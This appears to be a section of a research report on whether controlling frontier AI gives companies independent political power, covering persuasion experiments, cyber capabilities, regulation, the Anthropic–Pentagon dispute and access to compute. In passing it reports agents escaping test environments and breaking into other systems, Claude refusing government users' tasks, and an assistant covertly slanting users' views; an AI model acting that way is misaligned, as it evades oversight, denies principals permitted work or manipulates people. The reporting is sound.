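*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested whether talking with an AI model changed voters' views of real candidates. Two months before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans talked with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of typical campaign ads in earlier elections. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

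These effects are large by the standards of political advertising, but the conditions favoured the models. The researchers recruited people and paid them for their attention, and nobody argued for the other side. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 10,417 people, which found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign ads among people who saw the ads or used the chatbots. Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning, but thought ordinary campaigns could currently reach many more people.

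An AI company with a popular chatbot already has an audience, because people use the chatbot for their own reasons, and it might be able to influence them without arguing. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 2,582 participants an assistant that suggested slanted ways to finish their sentences. These participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, most of them did not notice the slant, and a warning did not prevent the shift. This is closer to what a company that controls an AI could do than a debate with a chatbot that openly takes a side.

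A change to a chatbot's instructions can reach the public quickly. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions and reversed it. Users easily noticed this crude change, but a slight slant on a few subjects would be much harder to detect.

Another result from Hackenburg and colleagues weakens the case that AI control is an independent source of power. They trained a small open-weight model to persuade, and it did about as well as GPT-4o, a leading commercial model in 2024. A political party could do the same without an AI company's permission. The AI company's remaining advantage is its audience, which newspapers, television stations and social networks also have.

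There is no good evidence that an AI company has used its chatbot to change the result of an election or a law. In the midterms, voters rejected data centers almost everywhere they could. This hints that the companies with the country's most popular chatbots either did not try to change voters' minds through their models or tried and failed.

### Knowing about security weaknesses before their owners do

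A model that is good at finding software flaws gives the company that controls it knowledge of weaknesses in other people's systems. The company can warn the system's owner, tell a government, keep the flaw to itself or exploit it. Unlike a threat to withdraw service, these choices affect organizations that have never bought anything from the company.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that these two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network without human help. The testers had not planted any weakness, so the models had to find their own way in. The conditions favoured them, since nobody was defending the network and OpenAI's usual safeguards were off. The result is strong evidence of capacity, but it provides little evidence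 of how often the models would succeed against a company that was watching for them. It also shows that OpenAI is not the only organisation that knows what these models can do, because the institute had access to them and measured it.

People have held this kind of knowledge before. The US National Security Agency reportedly knew about a serious flaw in Windows for more than five years, and warned Microsoft in 2017 only after someone had stolen the agency's tool for exploiting it. Since 2014 Google has employed a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software and usually gives them 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. In January 2015 the team published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to fix it, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Google did this without a frontier model, by employing very good engineers and enforcing its deadline on a rival.

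A frontier model can do such work faster and on many more systems than a team of experts can. That may be only a difference of degree. The amplifier hypothesis would explain this ability well in an intelligence agency, but less easily in a company that is a few years old and has no spies. By letting selected organizations use its Mythos model before others, Anthropic could influence who repaired their systems first.

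So far the consequences have mostly been cooperative. When an AI company warns a software maker about a flaw and the maker repairs it, the warning changes what the maker does, but the maker already wanted secure software. The G7's session with AI executives is the closest thing to a changed political decision, if Kirton is right that it was held because of Mythos.

### Supplying the expertise regulators rely on

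Officials who write rules for frontier AI need to know what the models can do, how companies test them and which safeguards are practical. The companies know most of this first. They can decide what to disclose, and they can pay much more than a regulator can for the experts needed to check it.

California's Senate Bill 1047 is probably the best example of a company's advice changing the text of a bill. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to its sponsors that it would support the bill if they made several changes. It objected in particular to penalties before any harm had occurred and to a new state agency for frontier models. In August the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, removed the agency, limited the penalties, and said the amendments addressed Anthropic's main concerns. Anthropic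 then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it.

The order of events is consistent with Anthropic having influenced the bill, and Wiener himself connected the changes to the company. The record does not establish why he listened. Anthropic may have convinced him with technical knowledge that nobody else had. It may also have been useful to him as a developer willing to support regulation, in which case its influence came from its standing, or he may simply have needed to reduce opposition from a rich industry. OpenAI also had a frontier model, opposed the bill after the amendments, and could not stop it in the legislature.

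Regulators in other fields also depend on companies. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing's expertise gave it influence over its regulator, but it did not make aircraft design a new source of social power. The business comments that Tran and colleagues studied offered little evidence, which also suggests that the companies' influence comes from something other than expertise. Private briefings may be better informed, but outsiders rarely see them.

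AI differs from aviation in that regulators can use the product to regulate its maker, a difference that could matter more later. If officials come to rely on frontier models to read safety reports, write rules and check code, they may depend on a company they are regulating. They could reduce this risk by using several companies' models or an open-weight one. No published case yet shows that a regulator reached a different decision because the developer had shaped its model's advice.

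### The channel that would best support independence

A clear conflict is most likely when an AI company withdraws its service, because both sides know when the service stops and can record what they offered to restore it. But if the company won this way, its power would look like that of any sole supplier. A win through persuasion would count as ideological power, and a win through expertise would resemble the influence experts have in aviation and medicine.

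Advance knowledge of security flaws would be better evidence, provided that the AI company did not use it to attack anyone. An oil company with the same money could not get this knowledge by hiring more lobbyists, and the knowledge does not depend on the AI company's popularity. It also goes out of date as owners repair their systems, so an AI company could keep its advantage only by continuing to control one of the best models.

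The most convincing case would be a government that changed a rule to keep receiving warnings from an AI company, after refusing the same change to an equally rich company that had no warnings to give. A sceptic could still call this a trade of information for a rule change. To answer that, the investigator would have to show that the government had offered a good price for equivalent warnings elsewhere and had found nobody who could supply them.

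## Who prevails when AI companies and governments conflict

In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on the military use of its model Claude, and Anthropic refused. The outcome of an open conflict like this, as with one between generals and ministers, shows what each side can use to make the other yield. A company's win supports the independence hypothesis if the government yields because it cannot do without the company's model, but not if a judge protects the company, because the company is then relying on political power.

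An AI company that wins a dispute with a government shows power in Dahl's sense only if it changes what the government does. Refusing to sell on terms it dislikes is not enough by itself, because any supplier can do that.

### How the dispute over Claude began

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the dispute arose. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Before March 2026, the department had identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic.

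In late 2025 the department asked for a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet run lethal weapons reliably on its own, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier, so Anthropic was not threatening to cut it off.

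On February 24 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and exclude it from government work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Claude essential to national security and compel Anthropic to supply it without limits.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Hegseth formalized the designation on March 3, under two laws. A day later his under secretary, Emil Michael, was still exchanging contract drafts with Amodei and wrote, "I think we are very close here", but they never reached a deal.

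The government threatened to use the Defense Production Act but did not do so. Using it would have tested more directly who controls a frontier model. The Act might have forced Anthropic to hand over the version it already had, but later versions would have depended on researchers who could resign.

### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended one of them along with the wider bans. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports that she wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other. As a result, MeriTalk reports, contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but they and other agencies could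 use it elsewhere.

In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and that it had denied Anthropic a hearing beforehand. The law in question covers adversaries who might sabotage a system. Lin found no sign that Anthropic would do this, or that it could reach a model already running on the department's systems. She also wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier. The ruling therefore protected Anthropic from punishment but did not give it a right to have its limits accepted. Weinger (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that the government was expected to appeal. About a week later, Michael said that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

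On September 25 the appeals court upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law it applied is broader. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority read it to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic could not switch off a deployed model, but it shaped each new version through training, and the department could not keep using an old one forever. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges also noted that Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users. The judges concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant the law for a contractor that openly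 enforces its own restrictions.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, so the exclusion remained in force.

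The two courts ruled 29 days apart on the same company, the same model and largely the same events. Anthropic's control of Claude cannot explain why one court ruled for the company and the other against it, because Claude was equally useful to the government in both cases. The wording of the two laws explains much of the difference, and the judges' willingness to defer to the government on national security probably explains some of the rest.

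Organizations without any AI have also beaten the government in court, much as Anthropic did in California. In 2025 President Trump issued executive orders that punished several law firms for their clients and past work. Four firms sued, and federal judges struck down all four orders, largely on First Amendment grounds. Other firms avoided litigation by promising the government free legal work.

### Public opinion and money

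149 former judges filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, along with retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The court still refused in April to suspend the exclusion. It considered the risk of judges managing military procurement during a war more serious than possible financial harm to one company.

In California, by contrast, Anthropic's public stand mattered because Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against speech. Anthropic's case would have been weaker if it had refused privately. This advantage came from constitutional law more than from popularity, since the same protection covers unpopular speakers.

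The government also tried to pressure Anthropic through its customers. More than 100 business customers told the company they had doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full ban could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company later claimed the designation had already cost it billions. Anthropic did not give in, and its record share sale went ahead in November with the exclusion still in force. Its investors' money helped it refuse, as the capital hypothesis would predict, whereas a small supplier that depended on the Pentagon would probably have signed.

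### How hard it was to replace Claude

By Emerson's measure, the department at first depended heavily on Claude. Before the break, an official told Axios that any separation would require an "orderly replacement" (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). When Hegseth announced the ban, he said Anthropic would continue to serve the department for up to six months. The department would not have needed to keep a supplier it called a security risk for that long if it could have left easily.

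The department was using Claude in a war at the time. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, software from the defence company Palantir that analyses classified data and helps select and rank targets. McNamee, citing *The Washington Post*, wrote after the ban that Claude remained a key part of the American campaign in Iran. A Marine Corps colonel said on March 20, however, that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

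Civilian agencies stopped using Claude much faster. The government's personnel office blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models within about a week. The difference probably reflects how deeply each agency had built Claude into its work. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a new model was simple, but the magazine found that reworking everything built around the old one was harder.

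In early March the department ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about the start of September. On September 10 Michael said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the department had stopped using the company's tools. Replacing Claude therefore took roughly seven months, a little longer than planned.

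The financial cost remains unclear. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the change had no operational impact, and that the department now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as well as open-weight ones (Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael said that soldiers liked the newer OpenAI models better. Both men had reasons to play down any trouble, because Michael had written the memo that justified the designation and Palantir sells Maven to the department. But contractors' trade associations told the California court about cancelled contracts and products their members had to re-engineer.

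One official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's software, which did not let staff build agents or connect a model to their email. Claude might have been almost as slow under the same restrictions, so the comparison doesn't prove that the department had given up a better model.

The department could accept the delay, and it kept its policy on surveillance and autonomous weapons, because it had another supplier. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department that included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as theatre in an internal memo. Michael also concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. By adding suppliers, the department used one of Emerson's remedies for dependence, which suggests that it had felt dependent on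 Anthropic.

The case is a weaker test of AI control than it appears, because Anthropic had already given up part of that control. On classified networks, it could not see how the department used Claude, enforce its limits or shut the model down. It kept only a contract and the ability to decide how it trained the next version. It also did not try to use the department's dependence on Claude as leverage during the war in Iran. The outcome shows that a determined government could replace a leading model in seven months, but it does not show what the government would have done if Anthropic had been able to switch Claude off overnight.

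### Governments that gave way

The American government partly reversed itself, though not over the two limits. On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would make its Mythos model available for defensive cybersecurity, and it briefed senior officials on what the model could do. Ten days later Amodei met senior White House officials. According to news reports that Lin cites, the White House budget office was preparing rules to let agencies use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. NASA had dropped at least some of its access to Anthropic's products only weeks earlier, and the National Security Agency belongs to the Defense Department, which was still excluding Anthropic.

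In February Trump had written that the government would never do business with Anthropic again. Lin's injunction of March 26 allowed agencies to return but did not require them to. They most likely wanted to because of the model's abilities, which makes their return the best evidence in the dispute for the independence hypothesis. An equally rich company without such a model would have had nothing comparable to offer.

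Even so, Anthropic had to make Mythos attractive. It committed substantial resources to national security customers for free, and there is no sign that it won any policy change in return. This is consistent with the capital hypothesis, since a seller with an unusually good product can often win back an angry customer.

The European Union gave way on a larger scale. Its AI Act was due to impose duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026. An amendment in force since July postponed those duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, 2026). Large European manufacturers had campaigned for a delay, and the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The rules for general-purpose models, which bind OpenAI and Anthropic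 most directly, became enforceable in August as planned. If control of a frontier model had decided the outcome, the EU would probably have postponed those rules.

The clearest case of a government retreating under threat of a company's withdrawal predates ChatGPT. In February 2021, Australia was about to pass a law that could make Facebook and Google pay news publishers. Facebook blocked news for its Australian users. Within a week, the government agreed to amendments, including one that required it to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before applying the law, and Facebook restored the news. Facebook's leverage came from a service that millions of Australians used every day, which supports the objection that any fifth source of power would be control of digital infrastructure in general.

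### Europe's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Governments with large markets have usually been able to make AI companies comply. When Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI regained access to the country by adding an age check, clearer privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data. In May 2023, Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. The threat was hard to believe because OpenAI needs customers and the EU is a market of about 450 million people.

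The European Commission can now do much more than the Italian authority could. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The Next Web* reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Both had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other systems. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

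Neither side has yielded yet. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such testing beyond the Commission's reach, so the companies may again rely on law. It would be more informative if the Commission ordered a change and a company withheld its best model from Europe in response. If the Commission then backed down because European firms and ministries could not find a substitute, proponents of the capital hypothesis would have to explain why equally rich companies in other industries had failed to win similar concessions.

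### China and its own laboratories

China's government seldom needs an open dispute with an AI company. Since August 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer the public generative AI that could influence opinion. The content must also uphold "core socialist values". The state also has influence inside some companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which now makes the popular chatbot Doubao, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

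When companies' interests conflict with a government's, the companies generally comply. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Several had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips, but they told their suppliers to stop work, even though American export rules already left them short of good chips.

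Technical limits can still prevent the state from getting what it wants. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use chips from the Chinese company Huawei for its next model. DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on them, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's chips for training. DeepSeek seems to have tried to do what officials wanted, so the episode doesn't show a company prevailing over the government, but it does show that an order to build a frontier model in a certain way may fail even when the company obeys.

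Beijing treated a financial company similarly before frontier AI became important. In November 2020, regulators stopped Ant Group's share sale, which would have raised more than $34 billion, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticized them. Neither Ant's wealth nor its hundreds of millions of users protected it. Anthropic also quarrelled publicly with its government before a record share sale, but that sale went ahead. The comparison is rough, but independent courts are a more plausible reason for the difference than control of Claude.

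### The conflicts compared

| Conflict | Who wanted what | Who yielded | Price | Resource that decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude contract, February 2026 | The Pentagon wanted all lawful uses; Anthropic wanted two limits | Neither; they parted | Anthropic lost defence work; the Pentagon spent about seven months replacing Claude | Rival suppliers |
| Federal ban and first designation | The government wanted to exclude Anthropic widely; Anthropic wanted to stay | The government, under court order | Lost contracts and worried customers for Anthropic | Free speech law |
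| Second designation | The same, for Pentagon work only | Anthropic, pending a rehearing | Part of the billions Anthropic says it lost | State authority over procurement |
| Mythos, April 2026 | Anthropic wanted agencies back; Trump had ruled it out | The government, in part | Anthropic supplied resources free | Probably the model's abilities, once a court had lifted the ban |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | The regulator wanted privacy changes; OpenAI wanted access | OpenAI | About four weeks without Italian users | State control of a market |
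| High-risk rules in the EU, 2026 | Industry wanted a delay | The EU | Protections arrive at least a year late | Economic weight and unfinished standards |
| EU inquiries, late 2026 | The Commission wants answers about escaped agents | Nobody yet | Possible fines | Undecided |
| Nvidia chips in China, 2025 | Companies wanted the chips; the regulator wanted them to stop buying | The companies | Less computing power | State authority |
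| News on Facebook, 2021 | Australia wanted payments to publishers; Facebook wanted to avoid them | Australia, in part | Several days without news on Facebook | Control of a popular service, without frontier AI |

Control of a frontier model probably decided the outcome only in the Mythos case, where the government gave up a boycott but not a policy. This evidence suggests that AI holders defeat governments that truly oppose them only when another part of the state takes their side. The conflict test therefore counts against the independence hypothesis for now. However, most of the evidence comes from one company's dispute with one government, and several rows of the table describe stages of that dispute.

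### Conflicts that nobody sees

Public disputes are also a biased sample. George Priest and Benjamin Klein, in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), argued that people settle when both sides can predict who would win in court. The cases that reach trial are therefore mostly close ones, and if both sides have equal stakes, plaintiffs should win about half of them whatever the legal standard. The same reasoning applies to disputes between governments and AI companies. Anthropic fought the designation, but in June it complied with the American order to suspend two of its models.

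Suppose ministries and AI companies disagree 100 times. In 60 cases, the ministry quietly drops its demand because it knows it cannot replace the model. In 30, the company quietly complies because it knows it will lose. The other 10 become public, and each side wins five. The companies have prevailed 65 times, but a newspaper reader sees an even contest. If the 60 and the 30 were reversed, the companies would have prevailed only 35 times, and the newspaper coverage would be the same.

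The Pentagon dispute may have led other companies to make hidden concessions. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. If OpenAI, Google and xAI now have fewer disputes with the department, they may agree with it, or they may be afraid to disagree. An investigator could compare drafts of their contracts from before and after March 2026 to see which limits they stopped asking for.

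Governments may also adapt in advance. For example, the Commission could leave a demand out of its questions to OpenAI because its own staff use the company's models. Agencies within one government are easier to compare than whole countries because they have more in common. If agencies that could switch to another supplier within a week kept making demands that dependent agencies had dropped, that would be evidence of power that cannot show up in the table.

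## Whether access to AI follows existing wealth and rank

The test of access is whether the people who get AI already had wealth, rank or state power. If AI control is an independent source of power, those who hold it should sometimes give access to poor or minor organizations and refuse rich ones.

Access can mean having enough computing power to train a frontier model, being allowed to use the most capable models, or using AI in everyday life. A country can do well on one of these and badly on another. People in the United Arab Emirates use AI more than almost anyone else, but American companies train the leading models.

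### The access gradient

The access gradient for everyday use is the slope of a straight line fitted to the log of AI use per head against the log of income per head, with one point for each country. If the slope is *b*, the line predicts that a country *k* times as rich as another uses *k* to the power *b* times as much AI per head.

At a slope of 0.7, a country twice as rich uses about 1.6 times as much AI per person, because 2 to the power 0.7 is 1.62. A country ten times as rich uses about five times as much. At a slope of 0, income makes no difference, and at a slope of 1, use rises in proportion to income. At any slope between 0 and 1, poorer countries use less AI per person but more for each dollar of income.

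The slope of AI access against income means little without a comparison, such as mobile phones. India has about 80 mobile phone subscriptions per 100 people and the United States a little over 110, although American income per head is about 32 times as high. On logarithmic scales, the slope between the two countries is about 0.1. It was much steeper when mobile phones were new and expensive, so a steep slope for AI may show only that the technology is young.

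### Who has the computing power

AI computing power is far more concentrated than income. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. That gives the United States about 30 times as much per person as China, while its income per person is a little over six times China's at market exchange rates. On logarithmic scales, the slope between the two is about 1.8. But American export rules keep many of the best chips out of China, so part of this slope reflects American policy rather than Chinese wealth.

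Ownership is just as concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. These figures are similar to the 72 percent for the United States but measure something different, because American companies also own data centers abroad.

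Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, and their share had been falling. That estimate leaves out smuggled chips and any computers that Chinese companies rent overseas. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggling through 2025 totaled the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Adding the smuggled chips would raise the Chinese share to roughly 8 to 10 percent, still well below Google's.

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimated that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate was based on satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures. Horinger may not be China's largest site, since Epoch AI also lists an Alibaba data center at Zhangbei with about 130,000 H100-equivalents, or 12 percent of Colossus 2.

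Horinger today is about as large as the biggest AI data center in the world was in August 2024, and the largest site's size has doubled every seven months since. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when it expects a Meta site in the United States to have 3.7 million. If both forecasts are right, the Chinese site will fall from 7 percent of the size of the largest American one to about 4 percent.

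Germany, Japan and France, all rich countries, were leaders in traditional supercomputing but had only marginal roles in AI computing by May 2025, according to Epoch AI. It attributes the change largely to the dominance of big technology companies, most of which are American. The countries' ranks changed, but the capital hypothesis easily explains this because private companies outspent governments.

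Malaysia, a middle-income country, seems to have moved the other way. Epoch projected that one data center there would reach about 490,000 H100-equivalents by October 2026, six times the size of Horinger. The local company G42 owns a larger site in the United Arab Emirates, which OpenAI will use. That site should reach 2 million H100-equivalents by 2028. Hosting a data center gives a government some leverage over land, electricity and permits, but no say in how anyone trains a model. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites research that found data centers suitable for AI work in only 32 countries. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 percent of the data centers that other organizations use for this work.

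The companies that use the most computing power do not always own it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each of five leading developers used in December 2025. The table compares these estimates with the value investors placed on each company, or on its parent, at about the same time.

| Developer | Rank by company value | Computing power used (H100-equivalents) | Rank by use |
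|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 1,583,000 | 2 |
| Meta | 2 | 996,000 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 1,743,000 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 1,190,000 | 3 |
| xAI | 5 | 615,000 | 5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent nearly all of it from cloud companies. Even so, OpenAI may have used more of it than Google's own laboratory, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years after the end of 2023, when it had about 103,000 H100-equivalents.

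The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.5, on a scale from −1 (complete reversal) to 1 (perfect match). Two unrelated rankings of five companies would agree at least this well more than a fifth of the time, so the table provides very little evidence either way. It also includes only companies that became leading developers. Adding Apple or Saudi Aramco, which are much richer than Anthropic but have no frontier model, would weaken the match. Investors also valued OpenAI and Anthropic partly for their models, so the wealth of these two companies is partly downstream of their AI.

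People with enough money can still rent AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a rich newcomer could in principle have rented some of the rest.

### Who was admitted to Mythos

Money was not enough to get access to Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and gave access to selected organizations through its Project Glasswing program.

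Anthropic named 11 outside partners: the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom; Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon's cloud business; the network equipment maker Cisco; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. All are American, and six are companies worth more than $1 trillion or part of one. At least four were also Anthropic's investors, cloud suppliers or creditors. The only nonprofit was the Linux Foundation, which supports free software that much of the internet runs on.

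The public list matches existing rank very closely, but it is incomplete because Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organizations that it did not name. According to a source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), these included the US National Security Agency, despite the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. British agencies had access through the UK AI Security Institute.

Anthropic did not auction these places. It committed up to $100 million in free usage to the project and gave another $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. Sellers often pass over people who can pay, so this is only weak evidence against the capital hypothesis, under which a company with a scarce product would be expected to sell it to the highest bidders. Ferrari, for example, chooses who may buy its limited-edition cars, and few people would say this gives it a new kind of social power.

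In early June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose partners whose code would be catastrophic to attack, and estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This rule favours large organizations, but wealth is not the criterion. A small nonprofit could qualify if it maintains widely used software, while a rich investment fund probably would not.

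Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. If any of them improved their security to qualify, they complied with a condition set by a five-year-old company, which is a small example of power in Mann's sense. But AI is not the only source of this kind of power, since Visa and Mastercard have imposed security standards on shops for many years.

### Who was left out, and who decided

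European institutions were the most prominent institutions without access. Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments used every day, and no European institution could see the findings. The Next Web reports that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU member states demanded access. Britain got access before the EU, whose economy is about five times as large, so wealth cannot explain the order. Britain's close intelligence ties with the United States might explain it, as might the AI Security Institute's experience of testing Anthropic's models.

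Anthropic was not entirely free to choose who got access. In the spring it proposed adding about 70 companies, for a total of about 120 organizations, and the White House objected. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes the objection to worries about security and a shortage of computing power. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes a reply in which the company denied that it was short of computing power. A month later Anthropic announced a larger expansion, after what it described as close collaboration with the government. The White House may have changed its mind or won unpublished conditions.

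On June 12 the American government overrode Anthropic's decision about who could use Mythos 5 and Fable 5, ordering the company to bar every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. It also said the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards.

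The order cut off powerful users along with everyone else. The British prime minister's office asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web (2026). Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, which was using the latest Mythos model, also lost access for a time. The government could switch the models off, but at first it could not block foreigners without also cutting off its own agency.

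| Date in 2026 | Admitted | Left out or cut off | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | About 50 organizations, including 11 named American partners | EU institutions and nearly everyone else | Anthropic |
| June 2 | About 150 more in over 15 countries | Organizations whose software Anthropic judged less critical | Anthropic, after talks with the US government |
| June 12 | Nobody | All users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | US government; Anthropic extended the cut-off to Americans in order to comply |
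| June 26 | About 100 organizations, for Mythos 5 only | Foreign partners; all users of Fable 5 | US Commerce Department |
| June 30 | The public, for Fable 5 | Organizations without approval, for Mythos 5 | US government lifted its controls; Anthropic kept its own limits |
| September | The EU's cybersecurity agency, for Mythos 5 | The same agency, for the newer Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic, after talks with the European Commission |

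In late June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of "cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", according to Fortune (2026), quoting the company. Anthropic later specified that these were American organizations. So nationality came before wealth when the government controlled the list most directly. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

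The amplifier hypothesis explains the June order better than the capital hypothesis, because a state used its existing authority to deny a technology to foreigners who could easily have paid for it. States did this long before AI. In the late 1990s Congress banned exports of the F-22 fighter, and Japan, a rich and close ally, was never able to buy any. Observers did not treat the ban as evidence that the plane's manufacturer had gained power over Japan.

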